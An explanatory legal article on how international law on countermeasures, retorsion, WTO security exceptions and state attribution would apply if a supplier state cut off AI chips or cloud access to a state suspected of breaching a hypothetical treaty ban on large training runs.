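# Urgent countermeasures in international law and the risk of acting in error over suspected AI training

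## How international law lets a state answer another state's breach

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that international law excuses because another state broke its obligations first. The state that takes it suspends one of its own duties towards the wrongdoer, without using force, to press the wrongdoer to comply again. The main statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or ILC Articles. A state must normally give notice and offer to negotiate before it takes a countermeasure, though in urgent cases it may act first. If no breach had in fact occurred, the state that took the countermeasure has itself acted unlawfully.

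Disputes over trade, aviation and seized property shaped most of these rules, but a dispute over artificial intelligence could fall under them too. Suppose a group of states has agreed to ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing. One party, the supplier state, controls the export of AI chips and is home to companies that rent out computing power. It sees signs that another party, the suspected state, has begun a banned run: chip orders through intermediaries, a jump in electricity use at one data centre, and a large block of rented machines working without pause. Lawful activity, such as running finished models for millions of customers, could produce the same signs. Inspectors would need weeks to find out which it is, and the run might be over by then. So the supplier state considers a cutoff, which would stop chip exports to the suspected state and end its access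 to rented machines before the facts are established.

### Chips, cloud access and training runs

An AI chip is a processor with circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers and an unusually large amount of fast memory, which make it easy to distinguish from a phone chip. Very few companies can make one. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, describe the bottlenecks in production. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the advanced processors inside them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of fast memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of these companies can therefore deny chips to a whole country.

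Cloud access is the rental of such chips over the internet, so that a developer in one country can compute on machines in another. A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers as it processes data, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers measure a run by its total arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a compute limit is a natural form for a ban. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold, though only to place extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A cloud provider can halt a run on its own machines at once, whereas refusing to supply new chips leaves those already delivered running, and they have a useful life of a few years.

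The United States already restricts China's access to advanced processors, whether China buys them or uses them through overseas data centres. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under approved export licences, and the Commerce Department has added limits on the use of advanced processors through overseas data centres. Washington adopted these controls as part of its competition with China over technology. It did not and could not present them as a response to the breach of a training ban, because no such ban exists.

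### No binding ban exists today

As of early December 2026, no known binding agreement between states banned or capped AI training, so the case of the supplier state is hypothetical. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit computing.

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have so far agreed only to talk. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in front of the UN General Assembly in September 2026 (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). A few days later, the White House announced regular talks with China, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aim to prevent misunderstandings, share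 good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might agree on when to notify each other of an incident, but did not expect them to take up AI governance as a whole.

After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on their content or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Spoken agreements can bind states in principle, but nothing public about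 either announcement concerns a limit on training.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and apart from Trump, its signatories are companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. If a company ignored the accord, that alone would not put any state in breach, because the ILC Articles cover obligations that states owe under international law. Multilateral talks have moved slowly even on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a conference on these weapons ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

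The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It can serve as the model for the missing agreement. Its Article IV restricts training, and a new international body would monitor AI chips to check that nobody used them to violate that article. Parties could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, which would not apply to sales to states outside the treaty. A supplier state that had accepted this presumption would be breaking its own commitment if it stopped selling chips to another party.

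### The 2001 Articles and their standing

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created in 1947. It worked on state responsibility from 1956 to 2001 and produced 59 articles with a long commentary. James Crawford, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, was the last expert to lead the drafting. The articles set out what follows when a state breaches any of its international duties. The duties themselves, whether they concern fishing, torture or AI, come from treaties and custom.

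The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2001, as ICRC's *International Law Commission Report* records. Any binding force they have comes from customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires it. The International Law Commission wrote at the start of its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) that its work involved both codification, which means writing down existing custom, and progressive development, which means proposing rules that custom did not yet clearly contain. The articles do not indicate which rules fall into which category.

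Courts have done much to raise the standing of the Articles. The International Court of Justice relied on the Commission's unfinished draft as early as 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The UN Secretary-General compiles decisions that refer to the Articles, and the April 2025 update, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025), runs to 41 pages. But some delegations at the UN pointed out in 2025 that courts had rarely or never cited certain provisions, so a high total number of citations is weak evidence that any one condition on countermeasures is customary law.

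States disagree about how far the Articles reflect customary international law. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025) said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that "certain articles go beyond existing customary international law", but did not name them. The United Kingdom, in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), ranked the Articles among the Commission's most important achievements. Yet in 2018 its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, had denied that a state must always give notice before it takes countermeasures against a hostile cyber operation. A government's support for the Articles as a whole therefore does not show that it accepts the notice condition, which matters greatly to an urgent cutoff.

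The Assembly has not decided whether to turn the Articles into a convention. Its legal committee, the Sixth Committee, last took them up in October and November 2025. Some delegations wanted a convention because it would bring legal certainty and could add procedural safeguards against abuse, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. Others feared that negotiators would undo rules that states already accept. The committee adopted a resolution without a vote that commends the Articles to governments and postpones the choice. The Assembly passed it on 15 December 2025 as resolution 80/159, listed in the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly* (2025). A working group is to discuss the subject in 2028, at four meetings over consecutive days.

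### The basic terms

A dispute between a landlord and a tenant shows how the main terms fit together.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Conduct attributable to a state that violates one of its international obligations (in the Articles, an "internationally wrongful act") | The landlord leaves the heating broken, although the lease obliges him to repair it |
| Injured state | The state whose own rights the breach violated | The tenant in the cold flat, but not a neighbour who disapproves |
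| Cessation | The end of a breach that is still going on | The landlord repairs the heating |
| Reparation | Restitution, compensation or satisfaction (such as an apology) for the harm | He pays for the electric heaters that the tenant had to buy |
| Countermeasure | A non-forcible act that would itself be unlawful, but that the law excuses because it answers a breach and aims at compliance | The tenant withholds rent until the heating works, in a country whose law allows this |
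| Retorsion | An unfriendly act that violates no obligation | The tenant stops taking in the landlord's parcels |

A tenant who withholds rent needs an excuse because he owes it, but he can stop helping the landlord with parcels for any reason because that was only a favour. For states, the excuse is in Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which places countermeasures alongside consent and self-defence among the "circumstances precluding wrongfulness". The purpose of the act also matters. Withholding rent to get the heating repaired is pressure, but continuing to withhold it after the repair would be punishment, which the rules on countermeasures do not permit.

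The excuse also depends on there having been a breach. If the heating was cold only because the tenant had turned down the thermostat, there was no breach, and he is behind with the rent even if he honestly believed otherwise. The Commission took the same view of states that act on a mistaken belief (the own-risk rule). This is the main difficulty for the supplier state, because it would have to act when it knows least.

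### Why states may take the law into their own hands

A state that finds countermeasures too risky often cannot go to court instead. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears a dispute only if both sides have consented, either in advance or for that case, and neither the United States nor China currently accepts its jurisdiction in general. The UN Security Council can order sanctions in some situations, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. A state that has suffered a breach may therefore have nobody else to enforce its rights, and countermeasures fill that gap. Abolishing them without putting a court in their place would leave many obligations enforceable only through protest and retorsion.

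One defect of self-help is that the state claiming to be the victim also acts, at first, as the judge. Its effect also depends on power, because suspending a duty hurts the other state only if that state needs what it loses. A small state with a perfect legal claim against a chip exporter may have nothing of comparable value to withhold. Smaller and poorer states raised this worry while the Commission was drafting. The Commission agreed, in commentary reproduced by the International Law Students Association (ILSA), that countermeasures are "liable to abuse" and that inequalities between states make the danger worse. It kept countermeasures but made them subject to conditions.

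A case from 1998 shows what the critics had in mind. During the Kosovo crisis, members of the European Community banned flights by Yugoslav airlines. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice from either side to end it. The International Law Commission (2007) recounted that the British government at first meant to give that notice but then stopped the flights at once, arguing that President Milošević's human rights record had forfeited his government's right to insist on the notice period. Yugoslavia protested that the measures were unlawful and discriminatory. Britain's legal position was weaker than an injured state's because Britain had not itself suffered the abuses. But any country that relies on foreign chips would recognize the pattern, in which the stronger party decides both that a breach has occurred and that the agreed waiting period no longer applies.

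The Commission's 1996 draft offered stronger protection by allowing a state targeted by countermeasures to take the dispute to arbitration without the other side's agreement. The Commission dropped that provision in 2001, along with its other rules on settling disputes. The delegations that asked in 2025 for a convention with safeguards were partly asking for something like it again. Under the current Articles, a suspected state that had done nothing wrong might have a good claim against the supplier state but no court in which to bring it.

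States can agree on different rules for a particular treaty, and under Article 55 such special rules prevail over the general ones. Without them, the legality of a cutoff turns on five questions:

1. Does the cutoff suspend an obligation that the supplier state owes to the suspected state? If not, it is retorsion and needs no excuse.
2. Did the suspected state commit a breach, and is the supplier state entitled to answer it?
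3. Did the supplier state follow the procedure, or was the case urgent enough for Article 52(2) to excuse it from giving notice and offering to negotiate first?
4. Does the cutoff stay within the limits on what a countermeasure may do, how much harm it may cause and how long it may last?
5. If the supplier state was wrong about the training run, what does it owe to the state that it cut off?

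## When a cutoff of chips or cloud access needs a legal excuse

A cutoff needs a legal excuse only if it conflicts with an obligation that the supplier state owes to the suspected state. Otherwise it is retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. The International Law Commission's commentary on countermeasures (2001) lists "embargos of various kinds" among the acts that may be retorsion, along with restrictions on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The Commission added that motive makes no difference. A state that stops trade to answer a breach needs no excuse if nothing obliged it to keep trading, but it does need one if it had promised to trade, however good its motive.

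The United States banned trade with Nicaragua in May 1985, and the International Court of Justice ruled on the embargo a year later. It held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it wishes, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. But the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the Court found that the embargo violated it. The treaty had an exception for measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the Court was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary. Without the treaty, the embargo would have been retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

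One act can also conflict with several obligations. The Commission gave the example of freezing a state's assets, which might breach several agreements with that state. A government therefore has to check every treaty it has with the target before it can call a cutoff retorsion.

### Four kinds of cutoff

The supplier state could cut off computing power in at least four ways, each involving different legal obligations. The most important existing treaties for chips and cloud services are the World Trade Organization's (WTO) General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

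| Measure | Obligations it may conflict with | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new licences to export chips | GATT Articles I and XI; any promise of supply in the AI agreement | Between WTO members, unlawful unless an exception or excuse applies |
| Stopping deliveries already licensed | The same, plus investment treaties if the buyer owns a business in the supplier state | The same, with more possible claimants |
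| Ordering cloud companies to suspend a customer | GATS commitments; data provisions in trade agreements; any promise of access in the AI agreement | Often retorsion |
| Remotely disabling chips in the suspected state | Sovereignty; the ban on intervention | Almost always needs an excuse |

States have a generally recognised right to control what leaves their territory, and international law limits it only modestly, as Shivam Kumar, a law student, wrote in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). For a state that refuses new chip licences, the main limit is GATT Article XI. It prohibits WTO members from banning or restricting exports to one another through quotas, licences or other measures, and permits only duties, taxes and similar charges. Article I requires a member to treat all other members as well as it treats the most favoured one, so refusing only the suspected state raises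 a second problem. The WTO has more than 160 members, including China, the United States and Taiwan. Between members, the Commission's example of an embargo as retorsion applies in far fewer cases than the commentary suggests.

The same trade rules apply when a state stops deliveries it has already licensed, but by then the buyers may have paid for the chips and built data centres to hold them. A broken sales contract between two companies is a matter for domestic law and does not by itself put a state in breach of international law. But if a company from the suspected state owns a business in the supplier state, such as a data centre waiting for its chips, it might claim compensation under an investment treaty for unfair treatment or expropriation. The United States and China have no bilateral investment treaty, so such claims would matter more in a dispute between other states.

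WTO law protects a chip buyer more than a cloud customer. Under GATS, members list the service sectors they open to foreign competition, and these commitments mainly protect foreign companies that want to sell into a member's market. GATS has no counterpart to GATT Article XI that would stop a government from restricting what its own companies sell abroad. A suspended customer's government might invoke one of the newer trade agreements that protect cross-border data flows, but their security exceptions tend to be broad. A cloud suspension is therefore the cutoff most likely to be plain retorsion.

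The legal position changes if the machines are in a third country. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. It also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave China's Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. If the supplier state ordered such a provider to drop its customer, Indonesia or Japan might object that the supplier state was regulating conduct on its territory. The supplier state could not answer that objection by proving that the suspected state had breached the AI agreement because, as the International Law Commission explained, a countermeasure excuses an act only towards the state responsible for the breach.

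Remote disabling is different because the supplier state would be acting on property inside another country. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) gives disabling the computers used to launch a ransomware attack as an example of a possible countermeasure, which implies that the act would normally be unlawful. Governments disagree about which rule it would break. France considers its sovereignty violated when another state causes effects on French territory by digital means. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can violate, but it accepts that they can be a form of prohibited intervention. A command that shuts down a data centre to force a change in national policy could be unlawful under either view.

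Chip design could blur this distinction. If a chip stopped working unless the supplier state renewed its authorisation each month, that state could disable it by not sending the next code, which looks more like refusing a licence than breaking into a computer. If the suspected state had agreed to this arrangement in a treaty, its consent would remove the objection based on sovereignty. A contract with the company that bought the chips would be weaker evidence of consent, because a company cannot normally give up its government's rights. The four measures also differ in how easily a state can undo them, which affects whether they are acceptable as countermeasures.

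### The security exception in trade law

A supplier state in the WTO might not need the law of countermeasures to defend a chip embargo against a GATT complaint. GATT Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. An act within this exception does not breach the GATT, so it does not require an earlier breach by the other side. GATS has a similar exception.

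The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" let the state invoking the exception decide alone whether it applies. A WTO panel rejected this reading in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods that crossed Russia by road and rail. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. If one did, Russia could judge what its security required, provided that it acted in good faith and that the measures had a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won on this point because its relations with Ukraine had broken down after 2014.

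In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its requirement to mark goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The tariff panels found that worldwide overproduction of these metals was not an emergency in international relations. The Hong Kong panel accepted that the situation there had caused serious tension, but held that an emergency requires a breakdown, or something close to one, in relations between members. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the rulings never became binding.

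Under the Hong Kong panel's reasoning, suspicion about one data centre might not amount to an emergency in international relations if the two states otherwise traded and talked as usual. The supplier state could instead argue that advanced chips indirectly supply the suspected state's armed forces, but that would depend on who uses the chips. Article XXI is more lenient about factual mistakes than the law of countermeasures is. The panel in the Russian case considered it irrelevant which state was responsible for the emergency, so a real crisis could justify an embargo under the GATT even if the suspicion behind it later proved false. The exception would not excuse a breach of the AI agreement, which would need its own security clause.

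### Suspending trade rules over another treaty

If Article XXI does not apply, the supplier state might argue that it suspended its GATT obligations as a countermeasure against the breach of the AI agreement. For breaches of WTO law, Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding forbids a member to decide for itself that another has broken the rules and then retaliate. The member must first obtain a ruling, allow time for compliance and get authorisation to retaliate, and the retaliation may not exceed the harm it suffered. The International Law Commission cited this system as an example of special rules that replace its general ones.

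Article 23, however, covers complaints about violations of the WTO agreements, and the supplier state would be complaining about a breach of a different treaty, the AI agreement. General international law also allows a state to respond to a breach of one treaty by suspending its obligations under another. The Commission rejected a rule limiting countermeasures to the treaty that was broken, partly because an injured state may have nothing equivalent to withhold. Since the WTO agreements do not expressly rule out countermeasures for breaches of other treaties, the supplier state could argue that it keeps its general right to take them.

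The main obstacle is *Mexico – Soft Drinks*, a 2006 decision of the WTO Appellate Body. Mexico had imposed a 20 percent tax on soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mostly affected the kind of corn syrup that US companies produced. It claimed the United States had violated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by restricting imports of Mexican sugar, and had then blocked the panel meant to hear the dispute. Mexico relied on GATT Article XX(d), which allows measures necessary to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". The Appellate Body held that this phrase covers a member's domestic law, not another state's treaty duties. It also warned that Mexico's reading would require WTO panels to decide disputes under non-WTO agreements.

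Mexico based its defence on Article XX(d) rather than directly on the customary law of countermeasures, so the ruling did not settle whether that law can excuse a breach of WTO rules. But the Appellate Body's concern about jurisdiction would apply at least as strongly to an AI agreement, because a panel of trade experts would have to decide whether a prohibited training run had occurred before accepting the supplier state's defence. The supplier state could therefore have a valid excuse under general international law and still lose at the WTO because the panel declined to consider it. The state could keep that loss from becoming binding by appealing to the inactive Appellate Body, but this would leave the legality of the cutoff unresolved.

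The same Mexican tax also led to claims by US companies under NAFTA's investment chapter, and the tribunals disagreed about whether a countermeasure could be a defence against an investor. In the case brought by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, the tribunal accepted in 2007 that it could. It rejected the defence on the facts because Mexico had not aimed the tax at making the United States comply, and because the tax was disproportionate. The tribunals in Corn Products International and Cargill held that investors have rights of their own, which a breach by their government cannot take away. On that view, a supplier state that cut off a foreign-owned data centre on its territory could have a complete defence against the suspected state and still owe the owner compensation.

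### Current controls on chips and cloud access

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 7 October 2022. According to the *American Journal of International Law* note *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), the first rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and some work by US citizens and companies for Chinese chipmakers. They also applied to foreign factories that used US technology. The US government said it was protecting national security and foreign policy interests, and cited the technology's possible uses in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

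The most relevant trade case on whether a chip embargo is lawful began on 12 December 2022, when China requested consultations with the United States at the WTO, the first step in a formal complaint. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists claims under the agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property on its case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reported China's argument that Washington was stretching the concept of national security too far. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, USTR repeated the US position that national security is outside WTO review. The complaint was still pending in January 2026, and as of June no panel had applied the GATT to controls on AI chips, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

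US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction more than once. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. A rule issued in January replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Among other conditions, exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to US customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s in November 2026 without publicly explaining why, after a quarter in which it had sold China $2.4 billion of chips from that generation. By then, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

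Three actors can stop a delivery, but only a decision by the supplier state raises the question of whether the cutoff is retorsion or a countermeasure. A seller's commercial choice is normally not an act of its government. If Nvidia stopped deliveries during a dispute over a suspected training run, the suspected state would have to show that the US government had instructed or directed the company to hold the United States responsible.

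Controls on cloud access are newer. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains. It had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

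BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, and shipments already in transit could qualify for a 30-day grace period, but both periods would be too long for an urgent cutoff.

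The rule also makes it harder to distinguish selling a chip from controlling it afterwards. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need a new US authorisation if it starts to rent installed chips to a restricted customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS may be claiming more power than Congress gave it, since the agency had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority. Even if a US court agreed, the rule would not necessarily violate an obligation to China, because domestic and international law apply separate tests.

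Congress may soon tighten the controls further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had approved adding three bills to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Location tracking could help identify a suspicious data centre, but it would not by itself allow anyone to switch the chips off.

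### Why governments avoid the word

Governments seldom say that they are taking countermeasures in the legal sense, so outsiders often struggle to tell which legal basis a measure rests on, as Dias observes. Governments have good reason to avoid the term, because invoking countermeasures implies that the act would otherwise be unlawful and requires them to prove an earlier breach. Calling the same act an export control avoids both. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions, and gave national security as the reason.

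Politicians also use the word "countermeasures" loosely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the November rule by promising to "take countermeasures", but the ministry did not specify them. If China merely declined to buy more US chips, it might not be suspending any legal obligation. A ban on rare earth exports to the United States could conflict with Article XI in the same way as a US ban on chips.

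Dias cites the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument as a rare case of explicit reliance on countermeasures. This regulation, in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens measures on trade or investment to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. The EU may respond with its own restrictions, including ones that suspend its international obligations, if the coercion violates the customary ban on intervention. Before the EU responds, the European Commission normally has up to four months to examine the case, and the Council, which represents the member governments, decides whether coercion occurred. The regulation shows that a government can build the requirement of a prior breach into its domestic procedure, but a training run could finish long before the EU reached a decision.

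### Economic pressure as unlawful intervention

The EU instrument rests on the premise that economic coercion can violate the ban on intervention. If so, a state may need a legal excuse for ending trade even where no treaty obliges it to trade. The UN General Assembly supported the premise in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Many developing countries have since relied on this principle to condemn unilateral sanctions.

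The International Court of Justice took a narrower position in the Nicaragua case. It defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. It did not find that the United States had intervened unlawfully when it ended aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed the trade embargo. A state that claims a chip cutoff is unlawful intervention would have to show how it differs from those measures.

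A country cut off from advanced AI chips could argue that it is more dependent than Nicaragua was, because Nicaragua could look for other buyers for its sugar, while the country may find no equivalent supplier. In a related essay on Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar argues that US chip controls undermine the equality of states and the right to development. But he describes the existing legal limits as modest and calls for new shared rules, so his essay supports changing the law more than it supports the claim that a cutoff already violates it.

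The purpose of the cutoff matters more to whether it is an unlawful intervention than to whether it is retorsion. The suspected state would have given up its freedom to carry out a banned run when it joined the AI agreement, so pressure to stop such a run would not concern a choice it remained free to make. The argument that the cutoff is an unlawful intervention would be stronger if the supplier state demanded more than the agreement required, for example that the suspected state close a lawful data centre or abandon permitted research.

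### Mistakes and the promise of chips

If a cutoff is retorsion, the supplier state owes nothing for a mistake. Suppose inspectors arrive after three weeks and find that the data centre was only running finished models for customers. A supplier state with no relevant obligation could resume deliveries or keep refusing them, and the suspected state would have no legal claim for the three weeks of computing power it lost. If the supplier state had promised chips, the own-risk rule would make it the wrongdoer on the same facts.

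An AI agreement could create the need for a legal excuse through the benefits it offers to attract members. The notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It present access to chips as an incentive to join. A supplier state could refuse chips to a non-party without breaking the agreement, but it might need an excuse to cut off a party that had accepted inspections. That protection helps make membership valuable, and it also gives the supplier state a reason to hesitate when it suspects a party of cheating.

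The draft promises only a presumption of approval, and a presumption normally allows for exceptions. A supplier state could argue that strong evidence of a banned run rebuts the presumption, so that a refusal would comply with the treaty and need no excuse. The suspected state would reply that the promise would mean little if the supplier's suspicion alone could end it. To avoid this dispute, the parties could state in the agreement what evidence allows a supplier to suspend deliveries. The draft does not extend the presumption to chipmaking equipment, because a country could build up a chip industry as a member and then leave the treaty. A refusal to sell lithography machines would therefore not break the promise, though between WTO members it would still have to satisfy Article XI or fall within an exception.

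## The breach that must already have happened, and who may answer it

A cutoff that breaks a promise to the suspected state can be excused as a countermeasure only if conduct attributable to that state has already violated one of its obligations when the cutoff begins. Evidence that the state could carry out a banned run, or intends to, is not enough.

The requirement of a prior breach is one of the least disputed in the law of countermeasures. The International Law Commission recorded that, before a 1930 conference in The Hague on codifying international law, every government that addressed the point considered an earlier wrong indispensable for reprisals, the older term for countermeasures. The International Court of Justice repeated the requirement in 1997 in the dispute over the Danube dams. Dias concludes that a state may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a breach.

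Article 49 allows countermeasures only to make a state stop a breach and repair the harm, so a state that expects a breach cannot take them while the other government is still complying. A supplier state that sees another party preparing a banned training run can protest, use retorsion or rely on a security exception, but it cannot yet take countermeasures.

Finland pointed out in 2020 that a state may be able to attribute a cyber operation only after it has ended, although countermeasures should normally be taken while the wrong continues. Dias accepts the difficulty but finds no exception for it. A supplier state would have the same problem if it learned who was behind a training run only after the run had ended.

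### Whose training run it is

A training run by a state laboratory is the simplest case. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state, whatever the organ's rank and whether or not its work is commercial. The conduct is still attributed to the state if the organ disobeyed orders. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means the state had given them. If the director of a defence laboratory used its computers for a banned run against orders, the state would probably be responsible.

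State ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran because the government had used its control to achieve a particular result. The supplier state would therefore need evidence of the government's role in the training run.

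Under Article 8, a private company's training run counts as an act of the state only if the state instructed the company to carry out the run, or directed or controlled the run. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in the Nicaragua case. The United States had financed the contra rebels and had considerable influence over them, but the Court required proof that it had effective control over the operations in which the alleged violations took place. Giving an AI company subsidies, cheap electricity and chips would not by itself meet that standard. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" over armed groups, but the International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was dealing with a different legal question.

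The Commission, citing a 1988 trade ruling on Japanese semiconductors, explained that administrative guidance, by which a government informally steers companies, is clearly an act of the state. If a ministry encouraged a company to exceed the training limit, the encouragement itself might therefore breach the agreement, even if the training run remained the company's own act.

The most likely basis for holding a state responsible over a private training run is its failure to prevent the run. The Commission gave the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for their act, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Such duties usually require a government to make reasonable efforts rather than to succeed. The supplier state would therefore have to show both that a banned run took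 place and that the suspected state failed to do something it should have done. A government that inspected its data centres but was deceived by a company might not have committed a breach.

That government may be in breach once it learns of the run and lets it continue. A warning from the supplier state could therefore help to establish the breach, because the suspected state could no longer claim ignorance. A supplier state that acts without warning gives up this advantage. The agreement could also make each party answerable for every run on its territory, however careful the party had been. The Articles allow states to agree to this, and proof of the run would then be enough to prove the breach.

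Dias explains that the supplier state has no excuse for its countermeasures unless the training run is attributable to the suspected state or that state failed to prevent it. This is true even if the company that carried out the run did something that would have been unlawful for a government. If the run is attributable to the suspected state, that state cannot defend it by showing that it was licensed under national law.

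### When a training run becomes a breach

Buying chips, building a data centre and hiring engineers are normally only preparation. In the Danube case, the breach began when Czechoslovakia diverted the river, and the construction work before that was not a breach. The International Law Commission relied on this case for the test that preparation is not a breach unless it predetermines the final decision. Under that test, most preparations for a training run would not be breaches, because the operators could still use the chips for something else.

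Some treaties prohibit steps toward an act as well as the act itself. The Genocide Convention, for example, also bans conspiracy, incitement and attempt. An AI agreement could likewise forbid undeclared stockpiles of chips or make it a breach to refuse inspection. A party could then answer the stockpile with countermeasures before any training began, but only to make the other state declare the chips or give them up. Without such a rule, a stockpile is only evidence of a possible breach, like unusual electricity use or chip orders through intermediaries.

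A state's open announcement that it will no longer observe the ban is harder to classify. In many national legal systems, a clear refusal to perform a contract counts as a breach even before performance is due. The Commission found no apparent equivalent in international law, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties treats an unjustified repudiation of a treaty as a material breach and allows the other parties to suspend the treaty in response. Suspension is a separate remedy from a countermeasure.

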